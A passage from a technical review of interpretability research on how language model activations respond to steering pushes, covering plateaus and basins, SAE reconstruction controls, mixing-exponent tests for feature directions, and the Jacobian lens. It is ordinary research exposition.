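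The researchers first varied the layers where they pushed and measured. With each additional layer between the two, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper. When they kept the number of intervening layers fixed, the same pattern appeared at every depth, although earlier layers had a stronger effect. A single layer with a hard threshold therefore can't explain the pattern, and neither can the final conversion to probabilities. Nonaka suggests that each layer moves the activation a little closer to a nearby real one.

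Small corrections can add up quickly over several layers. As an invented example, suppose each layer takes an activation that is a fraction $t$ of the way from $A$ to $B$ and moves it to $3t^2 - 2t^3$, which is a gentle S-shaped curve. An activation that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005, so after four layers it has almost returned to $A$. One that starts at 0.7 has almost reached $B$. Only activations that start very close to 0.5 remain in between, so the combined effect of several gentle curves is nearly a step.

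Shinkle and Heimersheim then tested whether the plateaus come from attention or from the feed-forward networks. Attention was a plausible cause because it uses a softmax to decide how much information to take from each token. Once one token's score is far above or below the others, further changes to it have little effect. They replaced the attention output at every layer with its average over the whole sweep, so attention still contributed to the residual stream but its contribution could not change as the push grew. The plateaus remained, so they do not require attention to respond to the push. When the feed-forward outputs were frozen in the same way, the plateaus disappeared.

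GPT-2 can have plateaus without LayerNorm, its form of normalization. The curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed LayerNorm. Normalization was a possible cause because it could produce a steep middle by itself: activations between $A$ and $B$ can be shorter than those at either end, and normalization makes a push have more effect when the activation is short. However, the modified model started as an ordinary GPT-2 and received further training, so its other parts may have learned to do whatever LayerNorm had done.

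The Jacobians of the feed-forward networks connect these results to the linear account. Their overall size was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary, where the output changed fastest. More neurons per unit of distance also crossed their thresholds at the boundary. The rise in the Jacobians' size can't be detected from the Jacobian at the starting activation.

Attention still matters for deciding which region an activation enters. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, suppressed the information that attention brings in from other tokens in a chosen layer of a GPT-style model and all later layers. Starting at a later layer generally changed the predictions less. They interpret this to mean that attention mainly selects a region using the context, and the feed-forward networks then refine the activation within it. This is compatible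 with the freezing test, which changed only one token and left the rest of the context alone.

### Basins and the barriers between them

Finlayson and colleagues examined this structure in newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Instead of stopping at a chosen angle, they followed a complete circle through an activation $x$:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\left(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right)$$

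Here $\hat{x}$ is the activation scaled to length one, and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Finlayson and colleagues passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured the speed at which the result moves as the angle changes. At each angle, the speed equals the length of $x$ times the gain of a tiny push along the circle. Flat parts of a sweep appear as dips in speed, which they call basins, and steep parts appear as peaks, or barriers.

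Along random directions, real activations lie in a basin with peaks at about 90 degrees on either side, so a random push can also reach a region where the output changes sharply. But by then the push has removed the entire original component of the activation, so the peak may be due more to what the push removed than to what it added.

When a circle through two real activations was run through several layers, a barrier separated the two, whereas synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally shared one basin. Finlayson and colleagues checked this on 128 new pairs of each kind per model. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

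This differs somewhat from the GPT-2 result, where synthetic activations had no plateau. In the newer models, synthetic activations do lie in a region of low speed, but they are not separated from one another. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Finlayson and colleagues measured the effect of only a few layers, while Heimersheim and Mendel followed the push from near the start of the model to its end.

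Here, "basin" describes only what the remaining layers do. Nishikawa and colleagues caution against taking the word literally, as a landscape in which activations roll downhill and settle. A model has a limited number of layers, each with different weights, so an activation never goes through the same step repeatedly until it settles.

Some basins correspond to recognizable behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues computed Llama 3.1's average layer 16 activation for Wikipedia articles in English, in Chinese and in Greek. They subtracted the English average from the other two to get one direction from English to Chinese and another from English to Greek. On a sphere that included both directions, they found three basins, and each language's activations fell into a different one. The English basin was the largest. As they moved along the Chinese direction, the model predicted English tokens in the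 first basin and Chinese tokens in the second.

Finlayson and colleagues found a similar pair of basins for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Researchers usually steer towards refusal at every token of the request and the answer. They pushed only the first token of the answer, but more strongly than usual, so that it moved into the refusal basin. The model then refused to explain why the sky is blue, and its later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. This is only one example, but it shows that crossing one boundary can affect a whole answer.

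### Steering into a basin

If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, a push of fixed length will sometimes fall short or go too far. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with the English-to-Chinese direction. For each token, they swept along the direction, found the deepest dip in speed beyond the starting basin, and chose the strength that placed the activation there. If the only other dip was in the opposite direction, which often happened when the output was already Chinese, they did not steer. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, they found no second dip and used a fixed strength.

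They compared this method with the plain difference between the English and Chinese averages, and with one strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The tests used 10,000 tokens from other Wikipedia text and 10,000 from general web pages. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese or from another language. The rest were neutral tokens such as punctuation.

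| Choice of strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web pages | Other languages, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned difference between averages | 59.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adapted to each activation's basins | 69.1% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen in hindsight | 79.1% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

All four rows use the same direction, so the differences come entirely from how far the activation moved. On web pages, a better fixed distance raised the share of Chinese tokens by 16 percentage points. Adapting the distance to each activation added another 3 points, which closed about 40% of the remaining gap to the strengths chosen in hindsight. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength already suited the text, adapting the distance closed only about 9% of the gap.

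Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. The result supports this conclusion, because a measurement of the model's geometry predicted a useful strength without tuning. But it is not decisive, because the comparison includes no other rule for adapting the strength to each activation, and some of the benefit might come from adaptation in general. A single well-chosen distance also gave most of the improvement over the untuned vector.

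The results imply that a direction's influence depends on where the push starts and how far it goes. The Chinese direction has a large effect partly because it leads from English activations to another region the model uses, and the push is long enough to get there. From an activation already in the Chinese region, the same push may have little useful effect. A ranking of directions made at one activation and one push length may therefore not hold at others.

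We can't tell how many directions matter from the number of regions. A model could have a separate region for every token in its vocabulary and still fit them all within a small subspace, because even 50 dimensions have room for an enormous number of regions. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to compare the directions that lead from one region to another, using many starting points.

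### Error correction or general robustness

The theory of computation in superposition predicts that later layers remove small amounts of interference, which would produce plateaus. But plateaus could also have a more general cause. Slightly different prompts often require the same prediction, so a model that predicts text well has to tolerate small variations in its activations. Training would then flatten the response around real activations whether or not the model used superposition. It would create no pressure to flatten the response around synthetic activations that never occur.

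Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect learned robustness of this kind. But error correction might be absent, or present but unrelated to the plateaus. The training results do not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that random networks lack plateaus and that plateaus develop during training. The freezing tests fit the threshold explanation well, since feed-forward neurons have thresholds, but a network could use the same neurons to build general robustness.

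The link between regions and final tokens suggests that later layers may partly restore an altered activation to the pattern of a familiar token. Each position starts from one of a limited set of token vectors, so this error correction would act on whole tokens rather than on separate features.

*in search of natural features* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that looks for thresholds more directly. It tests whether a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small acts as a noise gate, a device that passes strong signals and suppresses weak ones. Each direction's score compares the layer's responses to a tiny extra push in two cases: when the activation already has a large component along that direction, and when that component is small. A linear layer would score zero. Random directions scored close to zero, and SAE latents scored higher than typical text activations, as expected if thresholds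 are specific to features. But when the experiment searched for the highest scores from more than 100,000 starting tokens, it always ended at one of four directions, which mostly do not behave like ordinary features. The directions with the strongest thresholds may therefore serve some broader function in the layer.

Language models also correct themselves in ways that do not produce plateaus. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where independent vectors would average about zero. This reversal appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, and it developed during training. They suggest it may be one reason steering requires such large pushes. But they did not find it in GPT-2 or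 Phi, which both have plateaus, so plateaus cannot depend on it.

A sweep along a single direction is unlikely to distinguish error correction from general robustness, because both predict a flat start followed by a steep rise. Mixtures of directions are more informative. If individual features have thresholds, a mixture of two equally sensitive features would change the output less than either one alone. General robustness gives no particular reason to expect that.

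## Feature directions compared with matched controls

Pushing activations along a direction can change the output more than a random push of the same length, even if the direction doesn't represent a feature. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any vector built from them shares this pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers changed their controls several times, first in GPT-2 and then in larger models, and some conclusions changed as a result.

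### The dispute over SAE errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much the errors in SAE reconstructions of activations affect GPT-2 small's predictions. Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstructions as with the random points, depending on the layer. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but shrinking an activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee changed only one token, so a build-up of errors across tokens could not explain it.

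Gurnee recognized that the 4.5-fold gap might arise because the random points were isotropic. It had looked like a defect in SAEs because they are trained to keep their errors small, yet the errors seemed to fall where they did the most damage. Suppose a model responds equally to half of its dimensions and does not respond to the rest. Only about half of a random step's squared length then lies in the dimensions that affect the output, so the step produces about half the KL divergence of an equally long step entirely within them. Similarly, a 4.5-fold gap would arise if GPT-2 small used only about 170 of its 768 dimensions. Real gains decline more gradually, but the example shows how an ordinary error can look harmful when compared with a weak control.

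Gurnee compared individual SAE reconstructions with 500 random steps each and found that many were about as disruptive as a typical random step, while others were far more disruptive. This does not fit well with an explanation of the gap that would favour SAEs, in which an SAE has found the model's features, so its errors fall along a few of them and cross their thresholds, while a random step stays below every threshold. If that were the cause, nearly every reconstruction should be unusually disruptive.

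### A control with the covariance of real activations

Researchers had already tried random pushes that share the covariance of real activations, but Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in how they had built them. The earlier pushes led from the starting activation $x$ towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two other activations:

$$d_{\text{earlier}} \propto x_{\text{target}} - x, \qquad d_{\text{new}} \propto x_1 - x_2$$

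The new perturbation leaves all of $x$ in place, whereas the earlier one removes part of $x$ as it moves toward another activation. At the halfway point, half of $x$ is gone.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the erasing pushes raised KL more than the new pushes did, both with real activations and with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. The new pushes, which erased nothing, still had a much larger effect than isotropic pushes, and that effect was almost the same for real and synthetic activations. The covariance of activations therefore seems to explain most of why an ordinary difference between two activations has a larger effect than an isotropic push.

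Such a difference is not free of features. If activations are sums of features, then

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\right] d_i$$

so the push adds the features of one text and subtracts those of another. It works as a control because it mixes many unrelated features, and thresholds would suppress such a mixture much as they suppress noise.

Most of Gurnee's anomaly disappeared with the new control. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as covariance-matched steps of the same length. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes had a larger effect than the matched steps and sometimes a smaller one, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

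*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE error vector, so SAE errors still aren't random. If that half includes part of the activation itself, the reconstruction partly erases the original, as the earlier pushes did. The new control would then be too weak a comparison for SAE errors, though it is fair for most fixed directions.

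### SAE latents against the new control

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along individual SAE latents, choosing latents that were not active in the passage. Every type they tested had a larger average effect than isotropic random directions. Only some types, depending on the SAE, also had a larger effect than the covariance-matched control. Latents from SAEs that use fewer latents at a time had larger effects.

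In a longer write-up of the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) suggests that the sparser SAEs' latents may lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most. A latent could then have a large effect for the same reason that the difference between two random texts' activations does, so large effects don't necessarily mean that the sparser SAEs found better features.

Pushing along the latents of end-to-end SAEs changed the output less than pushing along those of ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents point more evenly in all directions and so overlap less with the high-variance ones. The effect of a push along a latent is therefore a poor measure of how well an SAE captures what the model uses.

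These comparisons average KL over about 2 million tokens. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at individual curves, the advantage of matched pushes over isotropic ones was less clear.

### Activations built from SAE latents

If SAE latents are the parts a model builds its activations from, a suitable combination of latents should behave like a real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues tested this by pushing real activations towards several kinds of target. They pushed the last token's activation near the start of the model in each of 1,000 ten-token passages, and recorded the point along the push where the final layer's activation changed fastest.

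Each synthetic target was a real activation with its active latents replaced by others at the same strengths. In the simplest version, the new latents were arbitrary. In another, each new latent was active about as often across texts as the one it replaced. The most elaborate version also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the rest.

| Target of the push | Distance moved at the steepest change | Share of the way to the target |
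|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Latents with copied angles | 21.7 | 56% |
| Latents matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| Arbitrary latents | 25.7 | 55% |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

The middle column comes from sweeps with a fixed step size, and the last column from sweeps that divide the whole path into 100 equal steps. Only the targets with copied angles resembled real activations when the change was measured by distance. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents", because the relations between latents matter too. But the frequency-matched targets were also further from the starting activation, which delays the change when the step size is fixed. The targets with copied angles did no better than arbitrary latents when the change was measured as a share of the way to the target. Much of their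 advantage by distance may therefore come from where the targets lay.

The last column also shows that erasure can't fully explain the effects of these pushes, so what a push adds must matter too. Halfway to any target, a push has erased half of the original activation, yet the sharpest change came earlier on the way to real activations than on the way to random points.

This seems to conflict with the finding that differences between real activations and differences between synthetic ones have almost the same effect. The reason may be that a push towards a real activation ends at a point the model reaches on ordinary text, probably in another basin. Adding the difference between two texts' activations to a third text's activation usually doesn't lead to such a point. The experiments also used different layers and measures, so this explanation is tentative.

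### Contrastive directions in newer models

In 2026, researchers compared contrastive directions, SAE latents and matched random directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The contrastive directions ran from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female, each computed from thirty matched prompts per side. The published curves cover all three in Gemma, but only the English-to-Mandarin direction in Llama and Qwen. The researchers took ten new prompts from one side of each contrast, such as English sentences, and rotated their activations towards the other side. Their random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts.

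Rotating toward the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than rotating toward the random differences. In most cases, the SAE latents behaved much like the random differences, whether they were the latents most active on the prompt, chosen at random, or typical of the opposite side. The English-to-Mandarin direction in Gemma kept its advantage in further tests where the researchers added vectors instead of rotating, perturbed layer 8 instead of layer 2, or measured KL divergence or cosine distance.

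The random differences rule out covariance as the main explanation, but the choice of starting prompts gave the contrastive directions some advantage. A push from English towards Mandarin subtracts what English sentences have in common, so it removes something present when the starting sentence is in English, whereas a random difference may remove very little. This is a milder form of the erasure that affected the earlier controls.

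A reader asked whether these pushes also changed the text. Ferreira da Silva replied that in Qwen3, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% when the push towards Mandarin reached about 20 degrees. A rotation of that size moves an activation by 35% of its length. The internal response peaked at about the same angle, and it first rose at about the angle where the text began to change. For this direction, distance in a late layer therefore predicted behaviour well. Ferreira da Silva added that how well steering works depends somewhat on the input and the concept.

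### Testing directions against their own mixtures

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test that compares two candidate directions with mixtures of the same two, so it does not depend on finding the right random direction. If each feature has its own threshold, the mixtures should need a longer push to change the model's output.

The researchers first remove from both directions any part that lies along the starting activation, and make the two perpendicular to each other. A mixing angle $\varphi$ then sets the proportions:

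$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2$$

When the mixing angle $\varphi$ is 0 degrees, the mixture is all $d_1$. At 90 degrees it is all $d_2$, and at 45 degrees it contains equal amounts of both. For each $\varphi$, they rotate activations from 30 short web texts towards $d(\varphi)$ and use the median change in a late layer to find the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$. Their threshold for each pair is half the maximum response of the weaker direction, so both directions reach it.

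They then find the exponent $p$ that best fits

$$(r_1\cos\varphi)^p + (r_2\sin\varphi)^p = 1, \qquad r_i = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_i}$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions on their own. The equation describes an ellipse when $p = 2$ and a shape that bulges towards a rectangle as $p$ grows. Dividing by each direction's own angle removes any difference in sensitivity, so $p$ describes only how mixtures compare with the directions that compose them.

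Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees. An even mixture of the two would also break it at 20 degrees if $p$ were 2, but would need 28.9 degrees if the thresholds were completely separate. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured $p = 2.40$, which corresponds to 21.2 degrees in this example. The mixture therefore needs only about 6% more push than it would at $p = 2$, but the fit was precise enough to detect this difference, with measured points lying on average 1.2% from the fitted curve.

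Mixtures of feature directions can still steer the text. After a 30-degree push towards an even mixture of "poverty" and "female", Gemma continued its story with a homeless woman who had no money.

### Exponents for six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, honesty and age, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, they kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them. Two natural-language directions can overlap, for example, because all ten start from the same English sentences.

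They also tested three other sources of structured directions: the 33 most active SAE latents in a sample of 10,000 web texts, directions optimised with Mack and Turner's method for a large late-layer effect, and principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B at layer 2. The last column converts each mean exponent into the extra push that an even mixture needs.

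| Kind of direction | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval | Median | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| Optimised | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
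| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The intervals for contrastive directions and SAE latents lie entirely above those of all three controls, but they overlap with each other, so the ranking of these two is uncertain. The evidence for optimised directions is weaker, since their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with every control's. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole directions instead of pairs. Each direction appears in many pairs, so the 318 pairs contain much less information than 318 independent pairs would.

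The random controls would probably have given an exponent near 2 in almost any model. A mixture of two isotropic random directions is also an isotropic random direction, so on average it breaks the plateau at the same angle as the original two. Random differences behave almost the same way, because each is an average over 30 pairs of texts, and a mixture of two such averages has nearly the same statistics. These controls show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce high exponents on its own. Principal components are a more demanding control, because a mixture of two principal components is generally not a principal component. They reflect the structure of the activations, and their exponent could have differed from 2 but did not detectably do so.

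A high exponent for one pair could also arise without thresholds, if the two directions have partly opposite effects. In the linear account, if two directions have equal gains and the changes they cause in a late layer have a cosine similarity of −0.11, an even mixture needs about 6% more push than either direction alone, just as it would with an exponent of 2.4. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a threshold because its mixtures contain only positive amounts of both directions. Reversing one direction would help, because partly opposite effects would then reinforce each other and bring the exponent below 2, while with thresholds it should stay above 2.

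Over hundreds of pairs, opposing and reinforcing effects should roughly balance, unless these concepts systematically oppose one another. A few strongly opposed pairs could raise the mean, but they would affect the median much less. The median for contrastive directions is 2.30, compared with 1.97 to 2.02 for the controls, so chance cancellation probably isn't the main cause.

### Rotations, other models and other texts

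If the exponent reflects something about the contrastive directions themselves, it should fall as the test directions move away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 40 contrastive pairs and gradually rotated each direction towards a random one, repeating this with four sets of random directions. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. Symmetry predicts the final value for random directions in any model, so the steady decline is more informative. It shows that directions near a contrastive one have some of its advantage over mixtures. A contrastive direction that only roughly matches a feature could likewise have a lower exponent than the feature itself, as the toy network with known features suggested.

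The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Yi-1.5-9B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The researchers also varied the layer where they applied the push, the layer and method of measurement, the threshold and the token position, and replaced rotation with addition. Across all these models and settings, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. These checks covered only contrastive directions, so although they show that the exponent stays above 2, they don't show that it stays above the exponent for principal components in every model and setting.

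One check is relevant to the curved-surface explanation, in which the directions that matter depend on the starting activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started from activations on English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code, and the exponent for the contrastive directions stayed above 2 in each case. This is expected if fixed features have thresholds, but a curved surface would produce it only if it bent very little along the directions tested. The researchers still consider a surface broadly consistent with their results. The test divides out each direction's sensitivity, so a direction could be strong in English and weak in code and have the same exponent in both.

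We can't infer from the exponents how many directions matter, since 33 contrastive directions could all fit in a 50-dimensional subspace. Researchers would have to find exponents above 2 for many more directions, which don't all fit in a small fixed subspace, to rule out such a subspace.

### Why SAE latents look ordinary in one test and special in another

SAE latents were about as weak as random differences in the comparison of response curves, but in the mixing test they had an exponent of 2.28, well above the controls. The two results are compatible because the first test measures how far a push must go along a direction, while the second measures whether a mixture of two directions must go further than either alone.

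As an invented example, suppose two SAE latents and a random difference all break the plateau at 40 degrees. The latents are then no more sensitive than the control. With an exponent of 2.28, an even mixture of the two latents would break the plateau at 42.1 degrees, so each latent alone still breaks it at a smaller angle than the mixture. In the response model, the latents would have low weights and an exponent above 2. Contrastive directions appear to have both high sensitivity and an exponent above 2.

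The two tests also used different latents. The response curves came from latents active on particular prompts, typical of the opposite side, or chosen at random. The mixing test used the 33 latents most active in a large sample of text, out of about 16,000. Their exponent of 2.28 may not be typical of the other latents.

A direction can pass the mixing test and still be useless for steering with pushes of moderate length, because the exponent does not depend on how long a push the direction needs.

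### An exponent above 2 does not identify a feature

If features have exponents above 2 and other directions do not, one could look for features without labelled examples of any concept by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but the search found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Even its necessity is uncertain, because no one has a list of a language model's true features to check this against.

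A later experiment also raised doubts about whether a direction must pass the test to be a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method that uses an average Jacobian to assign a direction to each token in the vocabulary. They tested 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Contrastive directions in the same model had exponents above 2, but the lens directions did not appear to be privileged. Because the lens had performed well in other research, they became less confident in both the lens and their own test.

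Both methods may be right despite the disagreement. The lens comes from derivatives, which describe the response to very small pushes, and under the linear account a direction can have a large gain without having a threshold of its own. Lens directions could therefore effectively raise the probability of particular words without being the directions that error correction protects.

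## Share of variance and share of influence

How much activations vary along a direction depends on the text and the model's earlier layers, while the effect of a push along that direction on the output depends on the later layers. A direction can therefore account for much of the variation in a model's activations and still have little influence on its output, or the reverse. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured a large gap between variation and influence in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

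### Why the two can differ

Suppose a later score is a weighted sum of an activation's components along perpendicular axes, and the components are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along axis $i$ and $g_i$ is that axis's gain, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_i g_i^2\, \lambda_i$$

Each axis contributes its variance times its squared gain to the variance of the score. Suppose one axis has a variance of 99 and a gain of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and a gain of 10. The first holds 99% of the variance in the activations but contributes only 0.99 to the variance of the score, while the second contributes 100.

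Ostrow and colleagues prove that the top directions of an average Jacobian can account for almost none or almost all of the activation variance. In their example, the later layers respond consistently along only one of two axes, and the variance along each axis can take any value without changing that response.

In trained models, variance and influence are partly related, but variance doesn't reliably show which directions have the most influence. Ostrow and colleagues found that pushing activations along principal components, the directions of greatest variance, produced much larger responses than pushing them along random directions. In Qwen3-14B, each principal component after the fifth produced about as large a response as the average Jacobian's direction of the same rank.

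A more extreme gap appears in models that control robots by predicting video and actions. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered eight such models by altering their camera images. A single direction accounted for 41% to 66% of the squared length of the resulting shift in activations, but keeping only that direction reproduced at most 7% of the effect on the robot's action. These are not language models, and the figures describe a shift caused by an attack rather than ordinary variation.

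### A direction for every token

The Jacobian lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues ran a model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and computed how a small change to the activation at one position affects the final activation at that position and every later one. They averaged these Jacobians over positions and passages:

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

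The unembedding has one row, $w_q$, for each token $q$. Leaving aside the final normalization, a small push $v$ at layer $\ell$ changes the score of token $q$ by $w_q \cdot \bar J_\ell v$ on average. This equals the dot product of $v$ with

$$j_q = \bar J_\ell^\top w_q$$

which is the lens vector for that token. Among all small pushes of the same length, a push along $j_q$ raises the token's average score the most. Averaging over many passages is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from whatever the model is doing with the word on one prompt.

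Researchers can use the lens to read activations as well as to change them. If they multiply an activation by $\bar J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding, they get a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the activation's "spider" and "ant" components:

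$$h' = h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c), \qquad c = V^{+} h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two lens vectors, and $c$ holds the amounts of each that best fit the activation, computed with the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$. Swapping the two amounts leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token. Most experiments therefore use the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

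### Sparse use of a large set

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, and together they typically span the residual stream, so combining enough of them can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by limiting how many vectors a combination may use. It contains every sum of positive multiples of at most $k$ lens vectors, where $k$ is usually no more than 25.

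Three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane span the plane. If each combination can use only one of them, the reachable points form three rays from the origin, which cover almost none of the plane. The J-space is likewise a collection of pieces rather than a subspace. Each piece has up to 25 dimensions, and there is one for every possible choice of lens vectors.

When activations in the middle layers are rebuilt from lens vectors, a median of about 25 vectors improve the fit by more than a control set of random directions does. Together, these vectors explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explains.

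Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. The model was evidently representing the category through many related lens vectors. When the list switched to another category, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

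These results fit a large set of directions, only a few of which are in use at once, better than one small subspace that serves every prompt, at least in the middle layers. In the first third of the model, the lens vectors lie in a small linear subspace, which agrees with the low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts found for pushes at the start of Llama. A few fixed directions may therefore account for most of the average effect of an early push, while many more directions are influential for later pushes.

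### Splitting a concept vector

Gurnee and colleagues compared variance with influence using concept vectors built without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance (here, its squared length).

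They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they swapped the item for another in the same category, using either the lens vectors themselves or one part of the concept vectors. All changes were the same size. A swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs.

A second test used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question. The researchers represented each intermediate concept by its average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways, minus the average for all the intermediate concepts. A swap counted as a success if the answer fitting the new concept became the most likely output.

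| Test | J-space share of variance | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

For the last column, the researchers swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens components at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept into those components. This removed most of the remainder's effect. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to change the J-space.

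That column is weak evidence for the task of naming an item. In the last layers, the lens vectors are nearly the same as the rows of the unembedding, so holding a word's lens component fixed there could stop the model from saying the word, no matter how the concept reached the output. The two-step result is more informative because the researchers fixed the components for the intermediate concept, not the components for the answer.

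Because the naming test uses vectors of equal size, it compares influence per unit of length. The J-space part has 6.5% of the original vector's squared length, or about 25% of its length, so the researchers had to lengthen it about fourfold to match the whole vector. In the original vector, the remainder is 3.8 times as long as the J-space part, so under the linear account the J-space part has the larger effect only if its gain is more than 3.8 times the remainder's. The success rates of 59% and 5% suggest a large difference in gain, but they can't be converted into a ratio of gains.

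### Why a concept vector is mostly remainder

A concept vector is a difference between average activations, and such a difference is largest where activations vary most. A result called Stein's lemma makes this exact for normally distributed activations. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model says a certain word, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations. Then

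$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(x)\,(x - \mu)\right] = \Sigma\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla g(x)\right]$$

The left side points from the average activation towards the activations at which the word is likely, much like a contrastive direction. The average gradient on the right is the direction in which a small push most raises the word's probability. A contrastive direction is therefore the average gradient stretched by the covariance along the high-variance axes.

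Suppose one axis has variance 1 and an average gradient of 1, and a second axis has variance 25 and an average gradient of 0.3. The contrastive direction has components along the two axes in the ratio 1 to 7.5, so 98% of its squared length lies along the second axis. A unit push along the contrastive direction raises the word's probability 43% as fast as a unit push along the first axis. This would produce the pattern in the concept vectors, where one part has most of the length and another has most of the influence per unit of length.

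Gurnee and colleagues use the lemma in reverse to find directions for words of several tokens. They take the average activation just before a word, subtract the average for other words, and multiply by the inverse of the covariance, which undoes the stretching. For single-token concepts, swaps along the resulting directions worked about as well as swaps along lens vectors. This supports the explanation, although the lemma applies only roughly because real activations are not normally distributed.

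### What the definition builds in

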